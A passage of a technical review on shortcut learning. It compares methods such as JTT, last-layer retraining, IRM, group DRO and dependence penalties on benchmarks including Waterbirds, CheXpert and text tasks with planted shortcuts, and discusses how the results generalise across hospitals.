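The method assumes that a briefly trained network relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly minority examples. Waterbirds fits this assumption well. In the early-stopped ERM run of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy on the worst training group was 7.1%, which corresponds to 4 of the 56 waterbirds over land. With $k = 20$, the 52 misclassified images would become 1,040 copies, about as many as the 1,057 waterbirds over water.

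If the first network trains for too many steps, it fits every training example and the list of mistakes is empty, a weakness that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also notes. Mislabelled examples are also likely to join the list, and repeating them teaches the second network the wrong labels. JTT therefore needs a small validation set with group labels to choose the number of steps and $k$. Setting $k = 1$ gives ERM, so a large enough validation set should prevent JTT from doing worse than ERM.

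Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. JTT also outperformed a method that minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. That method recomputes the set of hard examples throughout training, whereas JTT selects it once, while the first network still depends on the shortcut.

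### Last-layer retraining

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts from a network trained with ERM. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes a second stage in which the developer passes a small group-balanced dataset through the network, records the features just before the final layer and fits a new logistic regression to them. The background does not help to predict the label in the balanced data, so the regression should give background features little weight.

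Only the balanced set needs group labels, and the Waterbirds validation set has enough images to make a balanced set of 532. The second stage takes little compute because it fits only one linear layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied it to large networks trained on ImageNet, and minutes of training on a single graphics processor substantially reduced the networks' reliance on backgrounds and textures.

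DFR depends on the core feature being available in the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. These gains are consistent with their argument, but using earlier layers can't recover a feature that the network never learned.

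### When a group has no training examples

A classifier could answer "landbird" whenever the background is land and examine the bird only when the background is water. If the training data contain no waterbirds over land and the bird's appearance determines the label, this classifier is right on every training image but wrong on every waterbird over land.

IRM cannot exclude the rule if waterbirds over land are missing from every environment, because the rule then has zero risk and zero penalty in all of them, just like a rule that always uses the bird. One environment with some waterbirds over land would be enough to separate the two rules. If landbirds over water are missing as well, the background predicts the label perfectly in every environment, and IRM has no variation with which to identify the background as a shortcut.

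Group DRO takes the maximum loss only over groups with examples, so its guarantee covers mixtures of the three remaining groups. The rule has zero loss on all three. Balancing these groups does not help either, because every image with a land background still shows a landbird. JTT may put landbirds over water on its list of mistakes and repeat them, which weakens the link between water and waterbirds but not the link between land and landbirds.

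DFR can still work if the retraining set includes the missing group. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without minority examples had still learned to recognise the birds. If the first stage has learned the core feature, a developer could therefore photograph some waterbirds over land after training and refit only the last layer. Without such images, the logistic regression can learn the same faulty rule, and the developer can't detect the problem with a validation set that also lacks them.

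## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test these theories by planting a shortcut. They choose how often an attribute agrees with the label in the training data, then change that rate in the test data while keeping the core feature the same. If accuracy falls, the classifier must have used the attribute. The researchers also know which independence condition is correct, because they wrote the rule linking the attribute to the label.

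### The weighted penalty on birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds from photographs of gulls and warblers. The background matched the kind of bird in 90% of the training images, and they flipped 1% of the labels at random. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and repeated the experiment 20 times, with new data splits and new pairings of birds and backgrounds. They then tested each network on sets of images in which the background matched the bird at different rates.

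The metric was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Like worst-group accuracy, AUROC falls when a classifier relies on a shortcut that no longer holds.

The weighted MMD penalty had the highest AUROC, and its lead was largest on the test sets that differed most from the training data. Reweighting alone was the best of the methods without an MMD penalty, ahead of random flips and rotations of the training images, which leave the background recognisable.

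The weights mattered more than any other component. When Makar and colleagues removed them from both the loss and the penalty, AUROC fell, whichever of two procedures they used to choose the settings. With a strictly enforced penalty but no weights, the classifier's AUROC changed little between test sets but was poor on all of them. The theory predicts this poor performance when a penalty requires plain independence on correlated data.

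The conditional penalty is valid for this graph and needs no weights, but it also did worse than the weighted penalty. Makar and colleagues suspected that it splits each batch into groups that are too small, so they varied the batch size. With 16 images per batch, it was far less accurate than the weighted penalty, and its AUROC varied more between runs at every batch size they tried.

They also trained on data with no shortcut, where bird and background were independent. The penalty still raised AUROC, even on test images from the same distribution, as their bound predicts.

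However, this gain depended on clean backgrounds. Many of the original water scenes, such as small ponds that mostly reflected trees, were hard to recognise. Makar and colleagues therefore picked 200 land and 300 water scenes and made 19,000 backgrounds from them by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. With the original scenes, results varied more, and no method was clearly best when there was no shortcut. This also fits the bound, which predicts a smaller gain when the background is less distinct. When the training data contained a shortcut, the penalty kept its advantage on the original scenes.

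The X-ray experiment used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The task was to distinguish scans showing pneumonia from scans with no clinical findings, and the spurious attribute was the patient's sex. Makar and colleagues removed women without pneumonia until 90% of the women in the training set had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Pneumonia appears in 30% of the training images overall, and images of women without it make up only 2.5%. Each of these gets a weight of 7, so together they carry 17.5% of the total weight.

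These are the average AUROCs over five runs, with standard errors in brackets:

| Training | Sex linked to diagnosis, as in training | Sex unrelated to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD penalty | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |
| Conditional MMD penalty | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| Unweighted MMD penalty | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
| Reweighting alone | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
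| ERM | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |
| VREx | 0.60 (0.038) | 0.57 (0.036) |

The large lead over ERM is measured against a suspiciously weak baseline. While sex was linked to diagnosis, a rule that called every woman ill and every man healthy would have had an AUROC of 0.86. ERM reached only 0.71 under the same conditions, with large differences between runs, so it did not use even the shortcut well. The comparison with reweighting is more informative because both methods used the same labels and weights and did equally well before the shift. After the shift, the penalty raised AUROC by 0.06, about three times the combined standard error.

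The penalty did not remove the shortcut completely. If the scores of patients with the same diagnosis had the same distribution for both sexes, AUROC would not depend on how sex and diagnosis were linked, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.75 with the penalty, compared with 0.86 to 0.69 with reweighting alone. AUROC fell least with the conditional penalty, but it was lower from the start.

Makar and colleagues did not include IRM or group DRO in either experiment, but they did include VREx, which was the weakest method on the X-rays and also did badly on the birds. They attribute these results to its lack of weights and the need to split the data into four groups.

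### Right and wrong constraints

Kaur and colleagues built three datasets, one with a colour shift, one with a rotation shift and one with both. In the coloured digits, colour matched the label as often as in the original Colored MNIST task, at rates of 90% and 80% in the two training environments and 10% at test time. The rotated digits were turned by 15° in one training environment, 60° in the other and 90° at test time, regardless of the label. They flipped a quarter of the labels in all three datasets, which again limits classifiers that ignore colour to about 75% accuracy.

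The same kind of experiment used small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. The lighting matched the category in 90% of images in one training environment and 95% in the other, and was unrelated to it in the test environment. The camera's horizontal angle changed between environments independently of the category.

Their method, CACM, applies the independence that the causal graph implies for each attribute. These are some of the test accuracies, in per cent:

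| Method | Colour | Rotation | Colour and rotation | Lighting | Angle | Lighting and angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 | 65.5 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 61.7 |
| Group DRO | 33.9 | 60.6 | 25.3 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 62.3 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 65.8 | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 69.6 |

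The table is better evidence of the value of attribute labels than of the merits of the training objectives. CACM's large leads are all on datasets with a colour or lighting shortcut, where it received the colour or lighting of every training image while the other methods, including IRM, received only the environment. On the rotation task, where every method had the same information, CACM scored 62.4%, no better than several others. Group DRO used the environments as its groups here, which does not remove a shortcut that is useful in all of them.

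IRM scored 50.0% on coloured digits, against ERM's 30.9%, but a network that gave every image the same answer would also score about 50%, because the two labels are roughly equally common. The standard error of IRM's score over three repetitions was only 0.1 points. Kaur and colleagues chose the settings on validation data from the test distribution, where a constant answer beats a classifier that follows colour. Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9% for IRM on the original task. On the combined dataset, even CACM scored only about four points above guessing.

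To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the labels, Kaur and colleagues gave the network the lighting labels in every case and changed only the independence that the penalty enforced:

| Output must be independent of the lighting... | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| without conditioning | 72.7% |
| given the environment | 76.2% |
| given the label | 79.7% |
| given the label and the environment | 85.4% |

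The last row shows the correct constraint. Lighting is a causal attribute because the toy's category determined how often each lighting condition appeared. The penalty therefore has to condition on the label, and also on the environment because each environment contained different toys. On the coloured digits, whose shapes had the same distribution in every environment, adding the environment to the conditioning raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

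The weakest constraint still beat ERM by seven points and every method that used only environments by at least six. Attribute labels therefore helped even when the constraint enforced the wrong independence, though enforcing the right one added almost 13 points more. The wrong constraint was also riskier, because accuracy fell below 40% at high penalty weights. Researchers who can tune on the test distribution will avoid those weights, but a developer without such data might not.

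For the combined toy dataset, Kaur and colleagues deliberately introduced a different error by specifying camera angle as the attribute linked to the category and lighting as independent of it. CACM's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, close to ERM's 64.0%.

They also tested the claim that no fixed constraint suits every dataset. They generated inputs with only two coordinates, a core feature related non-linearly to the label and an attribute related linearly to it. The attribute was causal in one version of the data, confounded in another and selected in the third. They compared a penalty that conditioned on the label with one that did not, and neither was best on all three versions. These data are very unlike real images, but they test the theorem's claim in isolation.

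### When every method knows the background

The comparison on the original Waterbirds data is fairer, because every method received information about the background. Kaur and colleagues gave group DRO the four groups and used the two backgrounds as the environments for the other baselines. They also made a harder version in which they darkened half of the training images and added rain to all test images. These are the worst-group accuracies:

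| Method | Original | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Group DRO | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| MMD | 68.1% | 45.2% |
| C-MMD | 77.0% | 52.3% |
| DANN | 78.5% | 55.5% |
| CDANN | 69.9% | 49.7% |
| CACM | 84.5% | 70.5% |

In theory, the penalty should condition on the label here. C-MMD, which does this, beat MMD by nine points, but the adversarial method DANN beat its conditional version, CDANN, by almost nine points. The choice of which independence condition to enforce evidently matters, but details of training can outweigh it.

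On the original data, C-MMD and CACM both enforce independence from the background given the label, yet their results differ by 7.5 points, so the graph can't explain the gap. Where the penalty acts may be one reason, since Kaur and colleagues found that penalising the network's output scores worked better than penalising its features. Differences in batches or tuning may also contribute.

The group DRO figure is low compared with the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues had reached with their best version. CACM's 84.5% clearly improves on the group DRO that Kaur and colleagues trained, but not on that earlier result.

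In the weather version, CACM also had weather labels, which the baselines lacked. The strongest baseline, at 64.7%, was Mixup, which trains a network on blends of pairs of images. Rain never appeared in training, so part of the problem was handling an unfamiliar kind of image. General data augmentation can help with that even though it targets no particular shortcut.

### IRM on text with three kinds of shortcut

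Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM under better conditions. They froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features. This excluded the non-linear solutions that Rosenfeld and colleagues had warned about. They trained the same set of weights with ERM and with IRM, so any difference came from the objective.

They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting news articles from AG News into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions on IMDB. On each task they planted a shortcut in three ways:

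- **The label produces the shortcut.** They inserted a word linked to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" throughout the text. It agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test data. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- **A hidden variable influences both.** This variable changed some of the labels, and the inserted word copied it with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. In the test data, the word always contradicted the hidden variable.
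- **Selection creates the link.** They inserted nothing but kept mostly examples in which a real property matched the label, such as long romances and short thrillers. The share of matching examples was 70% or 90% in training, and the test set contained only mismatches.

When the shortcut predicts the wrong label for every test example, all test examples come from minority groups. Test accuracy is then an average over these groups, so accuracy on the worst one is equal or lower.

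IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, as the theory section mentioned, but the size of the gain varied widely:

| Shortcut | Amazon: ERM, IRM | AG News: ERM, IRM | IMDB: ERM, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

The gains ranged from 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data that resembled the training set, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut was still useful there and IRM relied on it less.

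The evidence is weaker for confounding than for the other two mechanisms. Grunenwald and colleagues also published their search for the penalty weight, which covered four weights and four levels of label noise. In that search, ERM beat IRM on confounded data for every dataset, noise level and weight. On AG News, for example, ERM's accuracy was between 78% and 88%, compared with 24.4% in the main results. The search averaged over two shortcut strengths, so its conditions were not identical to those of the main results, but they do not explain the reversal and describe IRM as consistently better.

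In the same search, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on label noise. With words that depended on the label, ERM reached 80.7% on AG News when no training labels were wrong, compared with 73.3% for IRM at a weight of 100. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%. Noise makes the core feature less predictive of the training labels, so ERM relies more on the planted word. When the core feature is reliable enough, IRM can lower accuracy even after the shortcut reverses.

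Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the environments while keeping the shortcut's average strength fixed. With no difference, IRM had no signal to use and behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough to help, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. This may partly explain why IRM did so much better here than in the experiments of Kaur and colleagues, whose environments differed by 10 points for colour and five for lighting. In Grunenwald and colleagues' main experiments, the difference was 20 points for label-produced and selected shortcuts, though only nine for the hidden variable. The two studies also differed in that Kaur and colleagues trained non-linear networks.

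The favourable conditions include the choice of penalty weight. Grunenwald and colleagues chose 100 because in 31 of 48 settings it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy after the shortcut had reversed. They also kept the classes balanced in every environment. On an anti-causal task, if class frequencies differed between environments, the best prediction for the same text would differ too, so the common classifier that IRM is designed to find wouldn't exist.

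### Gender and professions

In two further experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues used shortcuts that were meaningful in themselves. One used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had their profession's majority gender. The test set contained only people of the minority gender in their profession. The classifier never received gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

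Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%, with gains on every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% on the five closest pairs, such as physician and nurse, and from 58.4% to 85.3% on the five most distant, such as rapper and nurse. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that models rely more on gender when the rest of the text does less to separate the professions.

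The averages include some weak results for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, the closest pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing but far better than ERM's 8.4%. For DJs and paralegals, IRM averaged 6.6 points higher than ERM, but its standard deviation over three runs was 14.1 points.

Gender and profession are already associated in the original data, but the researchers still controlled the strength of the association. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the vocabulary of a profession would otherwise have been a much better predictor than gender. They set IRM's penalty weight to 1,000, ten times the value in the previous experiments.

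### Actor names: less shortcut, less accuracy

ActorCorr consists of film reviews in which a program replaces some actors' names. In the main experiment, the program changed names in 5% of reviews. Morgan Freeman stood for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Unlike "moon" or "sun", these names may already have carried positive or negative associations in the language model.

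Grunenwald and colleagues tested each review in its original form, with the matching name and with the misleading name. The average loss from the misleading name measures how much the classifier depends on the shortcut:

| Training | Accuracy over all three versions | Loss from the misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

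The smaller weight left most of the dependence in place and barely changed accuracy. The larger one removed most of the measured dependence but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points compared with ERM. On unmodified reviews, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.6%, while on reviews with a misleading name it rose from 57.4% to 67.1%. Whether the larger weight is worth using depends on how often misleading names will occur.

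Even the 4.9-point loss understates how much the names still affected the classifier, because it averages two opposing effects. At $\lambda = 100$, negative reviews lost 14.8 points when Morgan Freeman's name appeared in them, while positive reviews gained 5.1 points from Adam Sandler's. For positive reviews, the classifier had begun to use Sandler's name in the opposite direction. At $\lambda = 75$, positive reviews hardly responded to the misleading name, but negative ones still lost 12.4 points, so a single penalty weight could not remove both effects.

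The best penalty weight also depended on how common the names were, because the penalty could help more when the shortcut did more damage. When 25% of reviews received a new name, ERM lost 29.1 points if the name was misleading. IRM with $\lambda = 50$ cut this loss to 11.5 points and raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%.

Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with group DRO, Just Train Twice or reweighting based on a known bias, and they list this as a limitation. They set the strength of every shortcut themselves, so they had enough information to balance the groups or train group DRO. They showed that IRM can improve on ERM without using group labels in training, but did not test whether it would match a method that uses them.

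### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Experiments with planted shortcuts are good evidence about mechanism. Kaur and colleagues changed only the constraint and accuracy rose from 72.7% to 85.4%, so the constraint caused the rise. The experiments also show the direction of an effect, for example that a stronger IRM penalty reduced the average influence of the actors' names. The size of an effect is much harder to generalise, because it depends on choices such as how many labels to flip, how clean the backgrounds are and how completely the shortcut reverses.

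A small experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues suggests that a shortcut that ruins a choice between two similar professions may do less harm in a broader task. They built a version of Bias in Bios with six professions from different fields and again reversed the link with gender. ERM still classified 70.6% of the test biographies correctly, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed the gender clue. They ran the experiment only once and did not report results for IRM.

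The experiments also assume that the shortcut is already known. Makar et al. and Kaur et al. used the attribute labels in their penalties, and Grunenwald et al. used the attribute to build environments in which the shortcut varied. Three of Kaur et al.'s datasets combine a shortcut with an independent change such as rotation, which is harder than a single shift but simpler than several unknown shortcuts.

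Naturally occurring environments may not vary in a way that helps IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that tested IRM on sentence pairs from MultiNLI. IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, but it helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

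## Medical imaging studies of disentanglement losses

In medical images, shortcuts often come with the data, because scanners, treatments and patients differ between hospitals. Müller and Berens took one known shortcut at a time and compared how well different disentanglement losses protect a classifier against it. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0–4 or 5–9 | thin or thick strokes |
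| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or none | patient's sex |
| OCT (cross-sectional scans of the retina) | drusen (deposits under the retina) or none | an image filter |

Only the patient's sex is a natural attribute. The strokes are artificially thinned or thickened, and the filter removes a narrow band of fine detail to imitate scanner noise. For each attribute, Müller and Berens subsampled the training images until label and attribute agreed in 95% of them, while keeping both balanced. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the study, lists the counts for a CheXpert training set built the same way: 10,400 healthy women and 10,400 men with effusion, but only 546 women with effusion and 546 healthy men.

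Müller and Berens compared ERM, rebalancing by oversampling, adversarial training, and penalties on the dependence between a disease code $z_1$ and an attribute code $z_2$. The penalties are distance correlation, the mutual-information estimate MINE, and MMD. They also combined each of these methods with rebalancing. Their ERM baseline has both codes and both classifiers and lacks only the penalty.

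They trained every method five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the training data for validation. They then tested on three sets of images: the dataset's original test set, a balanced set with no link between label and attribute, and an inverted set in which label and attribute disagree 95% of the time.

### Results when the shortcut reverses

These are the AUROCs on the inverted sets, in per cent, with standard deviations over the five runs:

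| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Adversarial training | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |
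| MINE + rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. On the retinal scans, distance correlation plus rebalancing scored 98% and rebalancing alone scored 90%, which supports their conclusion, although the score for rebalancing alone varied widely between runs. On the X-rays, the only medical images with a natural attribute, rebalancing alone scored 84% and the best penalties scored 85%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Makar and colleagues had found a larger benefit on CheXpert, where their weighted MMD penalty beat reweighting alone by six points, but they used a different task and penalty.

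The ERM network had learned signs of fluid in the X-rays but gave sex too much weight, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found with backgrounds on Waterbirds. It scored 46% on the inverted set and 79% on the balanced one, whereas a rule based only on sex would score about 5% and 50%.

Rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation plus rebalancing also each raised AUROC on CheXpert's original test set from 79% to 88%. Every method scored 98% or 99% on the original retinal test images, which have no filter.

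AUROC is an imperfect guide to worst-group accuracy because it measures only how the classifier ranks patients. On the inverted X-rays, about 90% of the pairs it compares consist of a woman with effusion and a healthy man, so it mostly reflects how well the classifier separates the two minority groups. But if every healthy man had a score of 0.3 and every woman with effusion a score of 0.4, the ranking of these patients would be perfect, while a threshold of 0.5 would classify all the women as healthy and worst-group accuracy would be zero. The benchmark doesn't report accuracy by group and includes neither IRM nor group DRO, so its results can't show how disentanglement losses compare with those methods.

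### Why distance correlation needs rebalancing

Used alone, the distance correlation penalty did little better than ERM on the X-rays, but it matched the best method once the data were balanced. The theory suggests that balancing helps because it makes the penalty favour separate codes more strongly. When sex and disease agree in 95% of cases, the distance correlation is 1 if both codes represent sex, and removing sex from the disease code lowers it only to 0.9, even if each code then represents its own attribute perfectly. In balanced data, the same change lowers it to 0.

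MINE should face the same problem, since the perfect codes share 0.71 bits of information, yet it reached 85% without rebalancing. Its disease code predicted effusion correctly for 80% of the balanced test images, and its attribute code predicted sex correctly for 90%. Because effusion and sex nearly always go together in the training data, codes this accurate must be dependent there, so training can't have removed all the dependence. It seems to have stopped at a useful point in between. Mutual information may make that point easier to reach, because moving from copies to perfect codes lowers it by 29%, compared with 10% for distance correlation. Müller and Berens did not test this explanation.

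The 2024 forerunner offers a further clue, because it also reports AUROC on validation images with the same 95% link as the training data:

| Method | Validation, same link | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| Distance correlation | 98.3% | 53.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.5% | 67.4% |
| MINE | 93.8% | 87.7% |

A classifier that stops using sex should lose some AUROC where sex is still informative. MINE lost almost five points and distance correlation almost none, which suggests that the classifier trained with distance correlation still used the shortcut. Rebalancing scored 79.8% on the inverted set, eight points behind MINE. MINE's lead was only one point in the 2026 benchmark, which used a smaller network, so the size of the lead probably depends on the network or the settings.

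The choice of training checkpoint may also have worsened the results for distance correlation. Both studies kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Without rebalancing, the validation images had the same shortcut as the training images, so this rule favours checkpoints that rely on the shortcut.

### Leakage and training time

To measure how much of the attribute remained in the disease code, Müller and Berens predicted it with a nearest-neighbour classifier on balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%. They also recorded how long each method took to converge on one graphics processor:

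| Method | Sex predicted from $z_1$ | Filter predicted from $z_1$ | Minutes, X-rays | Minutes, retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85% | 84% | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 67% | 80% | 2 | 6 |
| Adversarial training | 69% | 76% | 19 | 11 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 61% | 65% | 8 | 12 |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 77% | 14 | 11 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 54% | 55% | 3 | 10 |
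| MINE | 52% | 53% | 52 | 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 50% | 54% | 23 | 63 |
| MMD | 82% | 88% | 5 | 9 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 60% | 96% | 1 | 7 |

(Adversarial training has a single code, which takes the place of $z_1$ here.)

Methods with similar AUROCs can differ in leakage. On the X-rays, the patient's sex was predictable for 67% of images with rebalancing alone and for only 54% with distance correlation added, but the inverted AUROCs were 84% and 85%. Removing more information about sex therefore matters mainly to a developer who needs a representation without it.

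A classifier can also perform poorly despite low leakage. Adversarial training left about as much information about sex in the code as rebalancing did, but its inverted AUROC was 20 points lower. The adversary pushes the code towards unconditional independence from sex, which conflicts with predicting the disease when sex and disease are correlated.

MINE's main drawback is that it is slow. It took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with three for distance correlation plus rebalancing, and more than eight hours on the small digit images. All of these results come from codes of only two numbers each. With distance correlation and rebalancing, the disease code collapsed onto a line, so it used only one dimension. Müller and Berens suggest testing larger codes, which could hold more complex features.

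### The weak result for MMD

On the X-rays, adding the MMD penalty to rebalancing lowered the inverted AUROC from 84% to 77%. Müller and Berens suspect that the kernel's sensitivity to how features are distributed caused the drop, and they call for further study.

Another possible explanation is that their printed formula compares the overall distributions of the two codes, so it also rewards identical codes. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and they did not report it as a finding.

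The retinal scans fit this explanation well, because both codes contained nearly the same information after training with MMD and rebalancing. A nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the filter from either code for 96% of images. It could predict drusen for 85% of images from the disease code and 80% from the attribute code. With rebalancing alone, it could predict drusen from the attribute code for 54% of images. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the X-rays, because their codes remained more distinct. Sex was predictable for 60% of images from one code and 77% from the other.

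### How strong the shortcut must be

Müller and Berens also varied the agreement between label and attribute in training, up to 98%. On the digits, no method improved much on ERM until agreement exceeded 85%. Gains were mostly between five and ten points at 95%, and the best methods gained 25 to 30 points at 98%. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at about 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but above 90%, where a defence matters most, adversarial training without rebalancing deteriorated.

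Müller and Berens justify a rate as high as 95% by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source and the negative cases from other hospitals. Networks trained on it relied on image borders, annotations and left/right markers.

A conspicuous shortcut can severely harm performance even when it agrees with the label much less often. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The drain was present in 75% of the positive training images and 25% of the negative ones. An ImageNet-pretrained network trained with ERM had an AUROC of 99.5% on test images that followed this pattern and 22.6% on images that all contradicted it.

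Kina and Petersen then left the network unchanged and recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. This raised the second figure to 73% and lowered the first to the same level. The recalibration keeps the order of patients within each group and only shifts one group's scores relative to the other's. The network must therefore have learned real signs of pneumothorax, which the drain had outweighed.

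The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which is low if either is low. Recalibrated ERM scored 73%, compared with 68% for a conditional form of adversarial training and 56% for last-layer retraining. Its improvement over standard ERM is too large to be chance, but its lead over adversarial training could be. The test set has only 25 X-rays for each combination of disease and drain, so an AUROC near 73% has a standard error of about seven points. Recalibrated ERM also requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain.

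With MedSigLIP, a frozen medical image model, recalibration overcorrected. AUROC rose from 57% to 87% on images that contradicted the pattern but fell from 89% to 76% on those that followed it, so the scores were now biased against images showing a drain.

### Several shortcuts at once

Müller and Berens warn that when training removes one shortcut, a network may rely on another. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the MINE penalty to several known attributes. In one experiment, the network classified brain scans as coming from people under 51 or over 57. In the training data, 90% of each age group had the same sex and 90% came from the same study, either the German National Cohort or UK Biobank. Two further experiments used pleural effusion on CheXpert.

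The pattern matches the single-shortcut benchmark. These are the accuracies on images in which the planted links were reversed:

| Experiment | Distance correlation | Rebalancing | MIMM-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans: sex and study planted | 41.7% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| X-rays: sex and age planted | 42.2% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| X-rays: only sex planted | 54.9% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

In the last experiment, Fay and colleagues also supplied MIMM-X with labels for age and other lung diseases, but left their natural links with effusion unchanged. MIMM-X scored less than one point higher than rebalancing in all three cases. On balanced brain scans, rebalancing scored higher, at 87.3% against 82.6% for MIMM-X, but its oversampling more than tripled the size of the training set.

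The mutual-information penalty alone reached only 54.0% on brain scans in which the links were reversed, because sex and study were much easier to learn than age and dominated training. Adjusting the weights of the classification losses during training raised this to 74.2%, and learned weights for the individual attributes brought it to 82.8%. A developer without such scans would struggle to find this kind of combination.

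### Evidence from new hospitals

In all these experiments, the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* cites an analysis of 83 studies in which almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy and nearly a quarter lost a large amount. Shortcuts are only one possible cause of these drops, because moving a model to a new hospital changes many things at once.

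In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the largest test of shortcut removal across hospitals, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The demographic attributes were age, race, sex, and race combined with sex. They compared methods including ERM, resampling, group DRO, and adversarial removal of the attribute with DANN and its conditional version. They measured fairness by the difference in how often the network missed disease between two demographic groups.

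On the Boston data, networks whose features contained more information about a patient's demographics tended to have larger gaps between patient groups. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to recognise scans without any finding. In detecting an enlarged heart, ERM had a 20-point gap between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap with little loss of overall AUROC.

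These improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere.

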